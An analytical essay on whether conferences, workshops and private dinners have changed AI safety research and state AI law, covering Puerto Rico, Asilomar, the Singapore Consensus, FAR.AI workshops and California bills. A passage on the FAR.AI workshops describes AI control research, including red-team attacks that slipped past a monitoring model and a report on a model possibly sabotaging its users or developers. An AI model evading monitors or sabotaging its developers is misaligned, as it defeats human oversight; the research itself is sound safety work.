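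That is awkward for supporters, who often say gatherings give outsiders a hearing. A start-up that sponsors a session at The Curve is not quite like a silent sponsor, but if people at AI gatherings choose whom to talk to in the same way, Anthropic will learn more there than the start-up will. The pattern is not universal, since junior biologists did well at the Gordon conferences. That may be partly because those meetings were small and residential, which makes unknown people harder to avoid.

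### Would a video call do?

The pandemic forced Scialog online, which made a rough comparison possible. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), from the same research group, covers five online and four in-person Scialog meetings, along with three much larger physics conferences. The online meetings produced teams about as well as the in-person ones. Assigned discussions mattered more online, while informal contact mattered more in person.

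RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025), an account by the foundation that runs Scialog, reports that online meetings were about half as effective at building a community as in-person ones. A smaller share of online participants submitted a proposal (80% compared with 88%), even though they had an extra week to write. The organisers tried to recreate happy hour on a virtual platform, with mixed success, because people were tired after a day of video calls. The online meetings were also a day shorter and took place during a pandemic, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

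*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) reports a similar trade-off across a much larger set of papers. During the pandemic, scientists worked with more distant partners, but the resulting papers had less impact. Again, much else changed in 2020, so remote work may not be the cause.

People seem to lose the ability to judge whether somebody means what they say when they meet online. In *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, a researcher says that at a conference you can arrange a collaboration in ten minutes and see at once how keen people are, whereas by email everyone says they would love to and it means nothing. This is one researcher's testimony, but a safety advocate and a supporter of faster progress would need to judge each other's sincerity if they were trying to make a deal. If a convenor only wants people to exchange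 information in small groups, a well-planned video call may work nearly as well, and people who cannot afford a flight to San Francisco could join.

### Acquaintances and bridges

The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation for some of this in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), long before anyone ran the experiments. He argued that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends as a source of news, because close friends tend to know each other and hear the same things, while an acquaintance moves in different circles. Among the men he interviewed who had found a job through a personal contact, most had got it through someone they saw only occasionally or rarely.

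Ronald Burt took the idea further in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004). A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have little contact, and someone who knows people on both sides can carry ideas across it. At a large electronics company, Burt found that managers who bridged such gaps were more likely to have ideas that senior colleagues thought valuable. His evidence is weaker than the Harvard experiment's, because clever managers may simply get to know more people. But the hurricane study gives the theory some causal support. Campos and colleagues found that conferences made a person's co-authors less likely to have worked with each other.

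Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a congressional aide gains more from meeting one alignment researcher than from meeting a tenth aide. It also suggests that much of the benefit goes to the convenor, who knows all the guests and can decide which of them to introduce. The convenor loses some of that advantage if the introductions succeed, because the guests can then contact each other directly.

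The experiments suggest that a single meeting does less to start collaborations between people whose work is very different. At Harvard, sharing a room increased joint grant applications most among people in the same clinical area. Of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, 11 had a clinical area in common, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Six years later, pairs with nothing in common had gained little from talking. A union leader and an alignment researcher may have more to learn from each other than two alignment researchers do, but on this evidence they are less likely to start something together after one conversation. Convenors who want to connect such different groups may therefore have to bring the same people back several times.

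### Events that change a whole field

All these studies count pairs or papers. A meeting might also change a field in ways that don't appear in these counts, by giving it a name, a set of standards or a sense of who belongs. In 2008, Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer introduced the term *field-configuring event* for temporary gatherings, such as trade fairs, award ceremonies and technical conferences, where people from many organisations meet and end up shaping how their field develops. The Dartmouth workshop fits this description because it helped establish AI as a branch of science, even though the participants produced nothing together.

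The idea that a conference can shape a field is useful for describing what happened, but it is hard to test. Researchers usually pick an event because the field changed afterwards, so conferences that had no effect are rarely studied. The Dartmouth workshop might have been overlooked too if McCarthy's name for the subject, "artificial intelligence", had not caught on.

*On Melting Summits* (2014), by Elke Schüßler, Charles-Clemens Rüling and Bettina Wittneben, avoids part of this problem by following the annual United Nations climate conferences as a series, including the disappointing ones. The early conferences helped create international climate policy, and the 1997 conference produced the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries. Over time the conferences took on more issues and attracted more people, many of whom came for purposes of their own. Expectations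 for the 2009 Copenhagen summit were enormous, but it ended without a binding treaty. Schüßler and colleagues concluded that the summits had lost much of their power to produce change and had come to maintain existing arrangements instead.

A year after they published this, governments adopted the Paris Agreement at the same series of conferences. A stale series can evidently recover, at least when governments have done enough of the bargaining beforehand. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any successful annual event. More people want to come, each brings another issue, and attending becomes routine. The Curve grew by more than half between its first and second editions, but it has met only three times, which is too few to tell whether the same thing is happening there. It also has no treaty to sign, so a failure would be less obvious than the one in Copenhagen.

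### From co-authors to legislators

The finding that carries over best to AI gatherings is that people who talk in a small group are more likely to start working together. An aide who phones a researcher she met at a workshop is doing much the same thing as a scientist who emails someone about a grant, since both take little effort and need only two people to agree.

Changing a law takes many more people. Suppose a weekend raises the chance that an aide will call a particular researcher about a bill from 10% to 18%, roughly the proportional increase found at Harvard. If one such call in ten leads to a new clause, and one new clause in five survives the hearings, amendments and votes, the weekend raises the chance of a change in the law by 0.16 percentage points for each aide. With 20 aides, the increase would be about 3 percentage points. Convenors and sceptics could reasonably disagree about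 whether that is worth the money or almost no effect at all.

The European Parliament seats many of its members alphabetically within their political groups. The economists Nikolaj Harmon, Raymond Fisman and Emir Kamenica used this to show that members who sit next to each other vote slightly more alike. But the members they compared belonged to the same party and sat together for long periods, which is much more exposure than a weekend with an opponent.

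No study here measures lab executives or state legislators, so these comparisons with academics are guesses. Meeting in person probably influences lab executives less than academics. A professor who meets a promising collaborator can start work the next morning, but an executive who agrees with a rival about slowing down has to persuade a board and investors, and may need a lawyer's opinion on whether competition law allows the conversation. State legislators could be easier to influence than academics, because many have tiny staffs and know few experts on AI, so one new contact might supply much of the advice they get.

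The hurricane result suggests that, if legislators behave like political scientists, a gathering will not lead them to write more AI bills but will change who helps write them. A sceptic who counted the bills would see no effect. Critics would take this change in helpers as confirmation that the guest list matters, because the people legislators would otherwise have called lose some of their influence.

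The effects also depend on the format. Scialog produced its large effects by putting strangers into groups of three or four and expecting a written proposal before they left. A policy workshop would be fairly similar if it grouped an open-source developer with two legislative aides and asked them to draft a clause by Sunday. Guests at The Curve can mostly choose whom they talk to and leave without agreeing on anything, so its effects are likely to be closer to Harvard's.

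## Have gatherings changed AI research?

Researchers who study conferences mostly count new collaborations. The best-known AI gatherings have instead produced documents: an open letter, a list of principles and a set of research priorities. Documents are easier to trace than friendships because each draft has an author and a date. Most of the ideas in the documents from Puerto Rico in 2015, Asilomar in 2017 and Singapore in 2025 existed before the guests arrived. The remaining questions are what the guests added and whether anyone did different research afterwards.

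### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it held its first conference, in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of its founders, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the aim was to get AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on safety projects they could start right away. Government agencies were funding almost no such work.

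The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the group photograph. They include Elon Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, Google's general counsel and the president of the main scientific society for AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for years, also attended, as did several economists and lawyers. The organisers admitted no journalists. Long panels covered jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive, and on two afternoons the guests talked on the beach.

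By July the Future of Life Institute had an open letter with thousands of signatures, a document on research priorities, a $10 million gift from Musk and 37 research teams to fund. The institute wrote in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) that "this one conference" had helped launch all of that year's work. Others also credited the conference at the time. *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, described the priorities as a result of the conference, and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, called Musk's gift an outcome of it.

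### What the organisers had settled in advance

Tegmark's book gives a different order of events. During 2014 the institute collected ideas for safety research from around the world and asked for comments on the list. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worked with volunteers to turn it into a draft for discussion. The guests improved and finalised this draft in San Juan.

Musk agreed to his gift before the conference. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Tegmark got in touch, and a few weeks later Musk agreed by phone to attend the conference and perhaps fund a research programme, which they would announce there. On 27 December he nearly backed out, fearing that a safety programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers carry on while paying lip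 service to safety. Tegmark argued that it would draw more AI researchers into the subject. Musk then emailed that the documents looked fine, that he would give $5 million over three years, and that perhaps they should make it $10 million.

Musk had promised the money about a week before the conference began. In San Juan he approved the detailed plans in Tegmark's hotel room, and on the evening of 4 January he told the guests that he would make a large donation. He did not give the amount because SpaceX had a launch two days later and did not want competing headlines.

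This contradicts the institute's own publicity. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that Musk gave the money after seeing how widely researchers agreed with the open letter. But the guests signed the letter at the conference, after Musk had promised the money. Tegmark's version is more believable, partly because he quotes the email and had reason to credit his own conference instead. *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI AI research grants*, a post on an effective altruism forum, named Bostrom's book as part of Musk's motive, which fits the tweet.

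The conference still influenced the gift by setting a deadline. Tegmark had approached Musk about the conference, and they planned to announce any research programme there. Without a January deadline, Musk might have lost interest or given the money to someone else. The Harvard experiment could not have detected this kind of influence, because all its participants attended an event and only their rooms differed.

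### Why the letter needed a meeting, or didn't

The open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first draft, according to that institute. Almost everyone at the conference signed the letter. It went online on 11 January and eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

Some prominent people signed without appearing in the photograph. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that helped organise the conference, lists Stephen Hawking, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the first 70 or so signatories. Norvig and Horvitz were already involved as members of the organising committee, but the example suggests that the organisers could have won support for the letter by email.

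Tegmark thinks the Puerto Rico meeting made researchers more comfortable with AI safety, because they saw that many of their peers took it seriously. Once the letter was public, critics couldn't say that people worried about AI safety didn't understand AI without saying the same of many of the field's leaders. The lab employees' letter of July 2026 may have worked in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for Puerto Rico is testimony from Tegmark, who organised the meeting.

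### What the money paid for

The institute opened applications about a week after Musk's public announcement. Around 300 teams asked for a total of about $100 million, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them. The announcement of the grants put their total at about $7 million, although the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million.

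The largest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). At the low end, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports a grant of $49,310, which helped pay one part-time researcher to study when advanced AI might arrive. Three teams worked on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State wanted them to detect unfamiliar situations. Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of weapons that use AI.

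The grants supported existing ideas about AI safety. One went to Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on the goals of superintelligent systems for years. The Future of Humanity Institute was delighted to see support for research it had been "pushing for so hard". But academics outside these small groups had had nowhere obvious to apply. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called these grants the first set aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

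Open Philanthropy, the foundation now known as Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought Musk's share, capped at $6 million for this round, would leave good proposals unfunded. Its staff judged it very unlikely that the call for proposals would otherwise have funded the extra projects. They also thought that some of the winning projects, though perhaps not most, would have found money elsewhere. These judgments are the closest thing in the evidence from Puerto Rico to a comparison with what would have happened without the grant, but they are a funder's opinion of its own grant. They also concern the effect of the money, which Musk had promised before the conference.

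Seven of the 11 recipients whom Kumar, Grace and Open Philanthropy name are in the Puerto Rico photograph: Russell, Dietterich, Roff, Katja Grace, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Francesca Rossi. Veloso, Fallenstein, Stefano Ermon and the economist Michael Webb are not. This is weak evidence that attending helped people win, because the organisers had invited people who were likely to do this kind of work, and published examples tend to feature well-known names. It would be more informative to know which of all 37 winners attended, and better still to know which of the losing teams did.

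People involved in the process had personal ties to one another. Howie Lempel, who reviewed applications for Open Philanthropy, is in the photograph. The foundation disclosed that the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. One of the analysts was Helen Toner. These ties show how early the field's researchers and funders had become one social circle. They don't mean that the panel chose badly, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality.

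Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the grant winners. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading universities withdrew between rounds, possibly for that reason.

### Did the field change direction?

Tegmark reports that scores of technical papers and dozens of workshops on AI safety followed within two years, many of the workshops at ordinary AI conferences. The grants paid for many of the papers, but researchers organized a growing share of the workshops with their own time and money.

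There is some written evidence of influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped define the field for machine-learning researchers, cites both the open letter and the priorities document as earlier calls for such work. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been at the San Juan meeting, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications. The citations show that the authors knew the documents, but not that they would have worked on something else without them. Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei were already interested in the subject.

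Open Philanthropy (2017) records that Dewey, who had helped to draft the priorities and run the grants competition, had become its programme officer for AI risk, a job that involved giving out grants. He may have influenced later research more than any single grant did, but he was a specialist in the field before the conference and might well have got the job anyway.

Musk and Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference and co-founded OpenAI 11 months later, but their attendance doesn't show that the conference led to the company. Tegmark mentions OpenAI as part of the field's growth but doesn't claim that the idea came from the conference.

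All this happened while deep learning was improving quickly and Bostrom's book was finding readers. Nobody has compared AI safety with a similar research field that had the same publicity but no founding conference, and it's hard to think of such a field. The Puerto Rico conference probably made some of this work happen sooner. The evidence for that is mostly testimony, along with a few documents that show the organisers' ideas spreading.

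### The 23 Asilomar principles

Two years later the institute held a larger conference at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. Tegmark's group photograph and list of late arrivals cover 147 people. They include Larry Page of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Critics of the technology industry such as Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker also attended.

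The organisers wanted to learn what, if anything, these people agreed on. Lucas Perry of the institute read many recent reports on AI, including ones from the White House, Stanford and a large engineering society, and listed the opinions in them. His colleagues grouped similar ones and cut the bureaucratic language. A month before the meeting, they sent the list to participants, then revised it heavily in response.

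At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they improved some, proposed several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. Some had more than 97% support.

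The published accounts don't show which principles the groups invented, so it's unclear how much of the list was new. At least one principle was older than the meeting. The last of the 23 is that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom, who was at Asilomar, had published an almost identically worded "common good principle" in 2014.

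The 90% rule favoured statements that people could sign without giving much up. One of Tegmark's favourite statements was a caution against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness. The groups rewrote it many times and replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but only 88% supported it. If all 147 people voted, it fell three or four votes short.

The rule also applied to each principle separately. If exactly a tenth of the guests had rejected each of the 23 principles, the average guest would have rejected two or three, and possibly no one would have agreed with the whole list. The real agreement was broader than the rule required, since some principles had higher support and most guests signed the full list on a sheet passed around the auditorium.

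Signatories could still disagree about what mattered. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which he called a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI. Tegmark thought the same principle had "real teeth", since anyone who insists that superintelligence is impossible violates it. Although both men signed, they would probably have funded different research.

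Tegmark has a better argument that something had changed. He wrote that people in Puerto Rico could never have adopted principles about superintelligence and existential risk, and that the most frightening word in the 2015 letter was "pitfalls". The comparison is useful but rough. Some of the difference may come from the guest list, since only 45 of the 79 people in the Puerto Rico photograph were also at Asilomar, where they made up less than a third of the guests. AI had also improved a good deal between the two meetings.

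### California's endorsement

More than 1,000 AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles within months. By August 2018 the principles had more than 3,800 signatories of all kinds, including Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Hawking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

A resolution by Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, prompted that announcement. In Techwire's *Kiley*, an interview about the plan, he said the legislature had looked at AI only in narrow ways, although AI would shake "just about every policy area". He introduced the resolution, ACR 215, on 5 April 2018. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it in either house.

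The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) clearly documents its link to the meeting. It reproduces all 23 principles word for word and names the meeting they came from. Kiley is not on Tegmark's guest list, so the principles seem to have reached him without his attending.

However, the resolution did very little. It expressed the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. It did not require companies to test models or report accidents, give any state agency a new task, or allow anyone to sue over a breach. The biologists' 1975 recommendations had far more practical force because similar rules became a condition of federal grants.

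The principles are also hard to find in later policy. In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), noted that the principles were not legally binding and suggested that legislators could use them in future decisions. It listed four recent bills on AI in government and automated decisions but did not tie any of them to the principles, although a connection would naturally have been mentioned there. Nobody had registered support or opposition. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records a 74 to 0 Assembly vote that August and referral to a Senate committee, but no further action.

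Company policies show at most a resemblance to ideas from these gatherings. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. One of the 2017 Asilomar principles is that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the charter does not cite the principles, and people had worried about an AI race well before 2017.

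Another principle calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei attended Asilomar, and in November 2026 he proposed speed limits on self-improvement. But that was nearly ten years after the conference, and he gave recent events as his reason. The conference may have made the subject easier for researchers to discuss, but no requirement in any law or lab policy is known to have come from its principles.

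### The Singapore Consensus

By April 2025, labs, governments and academics had all published their own research agendas for AI safety. On 26 April, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to find out what these agendas had in common. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the result.

The document sorts safety research into three parts. Development covers how to build trustworthy systems, assessment covers how to measure their risks, and control covers how to monitor them and step in after people have started using them. Each part is meant to catch some of the failures that get past the others.

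The Singapore Consensus draws openly on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio led for a group of governments, and on about a dozen earlier agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. A laboratory whose work matches the Singapore priorities may therefore just be following its own agenda from the year before.

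The document was also meant to include topics that researchers from industry, universities and civil society suggested. It gives a good overview of the field, but a list broad enough to please 100 people is little help in deciding what to fund first. A funder with $10 million has to turn down most of what it could support. The Asilomar organisers, by contrast, dropped any proposal with less than 90% support.

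The clearest follow-up is a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government AI institutes, the European Union's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The project has evidently kept officials and researchers from rival countries working on a shared text, which could help if they later want to run joint tests.

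No grant programme is publicly known to have taken its priorities from either edition. A funder's call for proposals would be evidence of influence if it cited the document and funded a topic the funder had previously ignored. A call for work on monitoring AI systems would not be evidence on its own, because many of the earlier agendas also included that work.

### FAR.AI's alignment workshops

FAR.AI's workshops focus on researchers' ordinary work and do not end in a joint statement. FAR.AI's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) describes a meeting of 160 people in Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 October 2024. Just over a year later, more than 300 attended a workshop in San Diego in the days before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, when many researchers would have been travelling there anyway.

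Most speakers brought work they had finished or nearly finished. In San Diego, Sam Bowman of Anthropic presented a 60-page report on the risk that one of the company's models would sabotage its users or developers. The analysis had taken six months and used information from hundreds of people. Colleagues from other labs could learn how he did it, but they had not contributed to the original idea.

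Both workshops included talks on AI control, which means using a model in a way that prevents it from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Developers might, for example, have a weaker but more trusted model check its work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research spoke about AI control in Santa Cruz. A year later in San Diego, Asa Cooper Stickland of the British government's AI Security Institute described how his team had tested such methods. One group of researchers looked for attacks that a monitoring model would miss, while another improved the monitor. After three rounds, about 6% of attacks still got through when the monitor was allowed to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless actions.

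Shlegeris and his colleagues published their main paper on AI control in December 2023, ten months before Santa Cruz, and anyone at the British institute could have read it. So although the idea appears to have travelled from a small nonprofit to a government laboratory through a workshop, it could have got there without one. The workshops may have helped Stickland's team improve the tests or meet the right people, but the programmes alone don't show that they did.

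Workshops can also spread the news of a decision. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside AI models, had given up on fully reverse-engineering them. It now preferred methods that help with a specific safety problem, even if they explain less. Nanda pointed to a study at Anthropic in which a simple technique had worked better than more complicated ones. So a research result changed his own direction, but his talk might have led a doctoral student in the audience to change her thesis topic. More than 300 researchers attended, and a few such cases would matter because the alignment field is still small.

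FAR.AI's accounts of the two workshops describe the talks in detail but include no survey of the attendees and name no paper that began there. If the workshops affect collaboration about as much as the Gordon biology conferences did, they add roughly one joint project for every ten that would have happened anyway, an increase too small to notice without counting. The acknowledgements in alignment papers would be an easy place to start, since researchers often thank the people whose comments changed their work. A reader could count how often attendees from different institutions thanked each other or wrote papers together before and after a workshop, and compare them with alignment researchers who did not attend.

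## Have gatherings produced state laws?

Laws are easier to trace than research, because legislatures publish each draft of a bill along with the votes and the names of its supporters. Private gatherings are part of the history of two California laws. Scott Wiener, a state senator, says that dinners and salons in San Francisco led to SB 1047, his 2024 bill on AI safety. The governor vetoed it, but a milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says its Ashby Workshops launched the policy behind SB 813, which became law in September 2026. The public record is poor for the months before each bill's first draft was published, when the gatherings took place.

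### Dinners with lab staff

Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast on AI and the law, he recalled that people he respected, including lab employees and start-up founders, had asked him to talk about AI safety. He "ended up attending a series of dinners and salons" where they described their work and their hopes and worries about AI. They thought too little was happening and that everyone was relying on the labs to keep non-binding promises, and they wanted to explore a policy instead.

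Wiener did not say when the dinners took place, who hosted them or who came. He was discussing AI safety by March 2023, and the salons took place that year. Seven companies made the labs' best-known promises at the White House in July 2023. If those were the promises that worried the guests, either some of the dinners took place after that or he has merged several conversations in his memory, as anyone might after two years.

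His account of what the dinners led to is also slightly ambiguous. After describing them, he said that "we started having conversations with a lot of different people", and that the first version of SB 1047 "was the result of those conversations", which could mean the dinners, the wider consultation that followed, or both. At least one person also explained AI risk to him at his office.

Wiener's account is still good evidence, because he wrote the bill and is the person most likely to know where he got the idea. He also had little to gain from crediting the dinners, since opponents had attacked the bill as the work of an insular group.

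### The outline and the charge of secrecy

In September 2023, at the end of that year's session, Wiener published an intent bill, a public outline of what a legislator is working on. He says he texted the link to people he expected to like it and people he expected to hate it, including venture capitalists and senior people in technology, and offered to meet them. He got very little feedback. Before he introduced the full bill, he sent a draft to several people who later opposed it. Some barely responded, and others told him it looked reasonable.

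Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis from that spring, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would have required safeguards against critical harms from developers of powerful models and the companies that rented them computing power. It would also have created a state body to oversee them and required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener says hardly anyone discussed the bill for three months, until some prominent X users who favour faster AI progress attacked it.

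Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, reminded Wiener that critics had accused him of holding "cloak and dagger type sessions" and hearing only from the safety side. Wiener said the accusations came from "conspiracy-brain" on X and that his office had been extremely open.

The outline is good evidence against the charge of secret drafting. It was public about five months before the bill, and anyone can compare the two. Wiener says they were largely consistent. But outsiders can't check the text messages or the private draft, because he declined to say who received the draft.

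His answer to the complaint that he heard from only one side is weaker. By September 2023 he had already decided to write about catastrophic risk, so an investor who received his text was being asked to comment on a plan that others had helped to shape. Those people had helped set the agenda, even if the investor could have objected to every line. Some of the dinner guests may have been sceptics, but he didn't mention any.

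The lack of response to Wiener's outline also helps explain why people hold dinners. Wiener didn't blame the people who ignored it, because they had companies to run and may have expected the bill to die quickly. A link in a text message is easy to put off. Those who received the link had a chance to speak, but dinner guests had a real advantage because they had a senator's attention for an evening.

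### What open-source developers won

Once the fight began, open-source developers got much of what they asked for. Many feared that the bill would require them to be able to shut down copies of a model running on other people's machines. Supporters thought this was a misreading, but Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the shutdown requirement did not apply to those copies. Another amendment, in June, limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Without a cost threshold, the bill would have covered more and more models as computing power became cheaper.

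As far as anyone knows, the people who won these changes had not been at the dinners. They got the bill changed within a few months by complaining in public, which is evidence against the fear that a bill drafted among friends is nearly impossible to change later. But Wiener called the fight exceptionally painful and said he lost some of his supporters over it. He also thought both sides had described the bill as much bigger than it was.

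### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate then approved the final version by 29 to 9. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of a later bill that reprints the legislature's analyses.

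Newsom also set up a working group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener says it included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to the bill. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with what he considered the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. When the group's report came out in 2025, he added several of its recommendations. His office's press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, promoted SB 53 as a way to enact the group's advice, and Newsom signed the bill that autumn.

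Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a company that skipped safety testing could have been sued if something went wrong. "That didn't fly", he said, so SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Companies must report dangerous incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lab employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. One draft would also have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the final law does not include this requirement.

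Little of SB 53's content can be traced to the dinners. CalCompute reportedly came from Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047. The disclosure rules followed the advice of experts Newsom had chosen. The bill's subject has a clearer link to the dinners, since SB 53 is about catastrophic risk from the most capable models, and the lab employees had wanted to discuss safety risks with Wiener.

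A rough comparison suggests that the dinners affected Wiener's choice of subject. He named several colleagues who know a lot about AI, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Steve Padilla. According to the analyses that CalMatters reprints, Bauer-Kahan wrote bills in 2023 and 2024 against discrimination by automated systems, and Padilla wrote one in the same period on how the state buys such systems. Wiener, who had gone to the dinners, wrote the bill about catastrophes.

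One would expect that pattern if the dinners mattered, but three legislators are a small sample, and Bauer-Kahan and Padilla may have gone to similar dinners. Wiener was also an obvious person to invite. He says that lab employees came up to him on the street to thank him for his work on AI, so he could hardly have avoided the subject for long. Public alarm was growing anyway, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The dinners probably help explain why California had a bill on catastrophic risk as early as February 2024, but they explain much less about the law it passed in 2025.

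### 180 guests at a resort in Virginia

Fathom held the first Ashby Workshops in January 2025 at a resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington. It invited 180 people from business, government, universities and nonprofits. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* names eight of them, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and two former congressmen. Another was Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, who was then helping to lead Newsom's working group. A guest who wrote about the event for the American Psychoanalytic Association recalled that the organisers repeatedly explained the Chatham House Rule so that the "heavy hitters" could talk candidly.

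Fathom says conversations at the workshops led to "launching and advancing" a policy model based on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. Taken literally, this would mean that the idea that became SB 813 originated at the workshops, though some of Fathom's own documents suggest they played a smaller part.

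Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025), a summary dated 1 February, reports particularly strong agreement that the United States must lead the world in AI and that people need education about it. It does not mention independent verification. The summary is short, so the omission proves little, but if the guests had just launched a new model of regulation, the summary would probably have mentioned it.

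*How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, by Fathom's chief strategy officer, Andrew Freedman, gives a fuller history. Fathom started with examples of industries that had governed themselves well. American railway companies, for instance, agreed on time zones in 1883, and the federal government wrote them into law 35 years later. In polls Fathom published in 2024, 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop rules for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. Fathom then discussed private governance with hundreds of people over several months.

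According to Freedman, the guests at Ashby worried that people were discussing rules for the AI of the day, which would soon be out of date, and thought regulators should be willing to get things wrong. Both points favoured a system that could correct itself quickly, which pushed Fathom towards a form of private governance called regulatory markets.

The workshops may therefore have helped Fathom choose between versions of an idea it already liked. Freedman's history also comes from the convenor, but it is more believable than the claim on the event's page because Freedman gives more detail and credits the workshops with less. The event page also advertises the next edition.

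### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Under their plan, a government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that does a poor job.

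The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version, in which a developer that passes a private body's checks gets some protection from lawsuits. Fathom says that Hadfield's and Ball's work inspired its model, and it describes both as Ashby alumni. Since Clark also attended, the guests more likely brought the idea with them than developed it in their discussions. Ball later became a policy fellow at Fathom.

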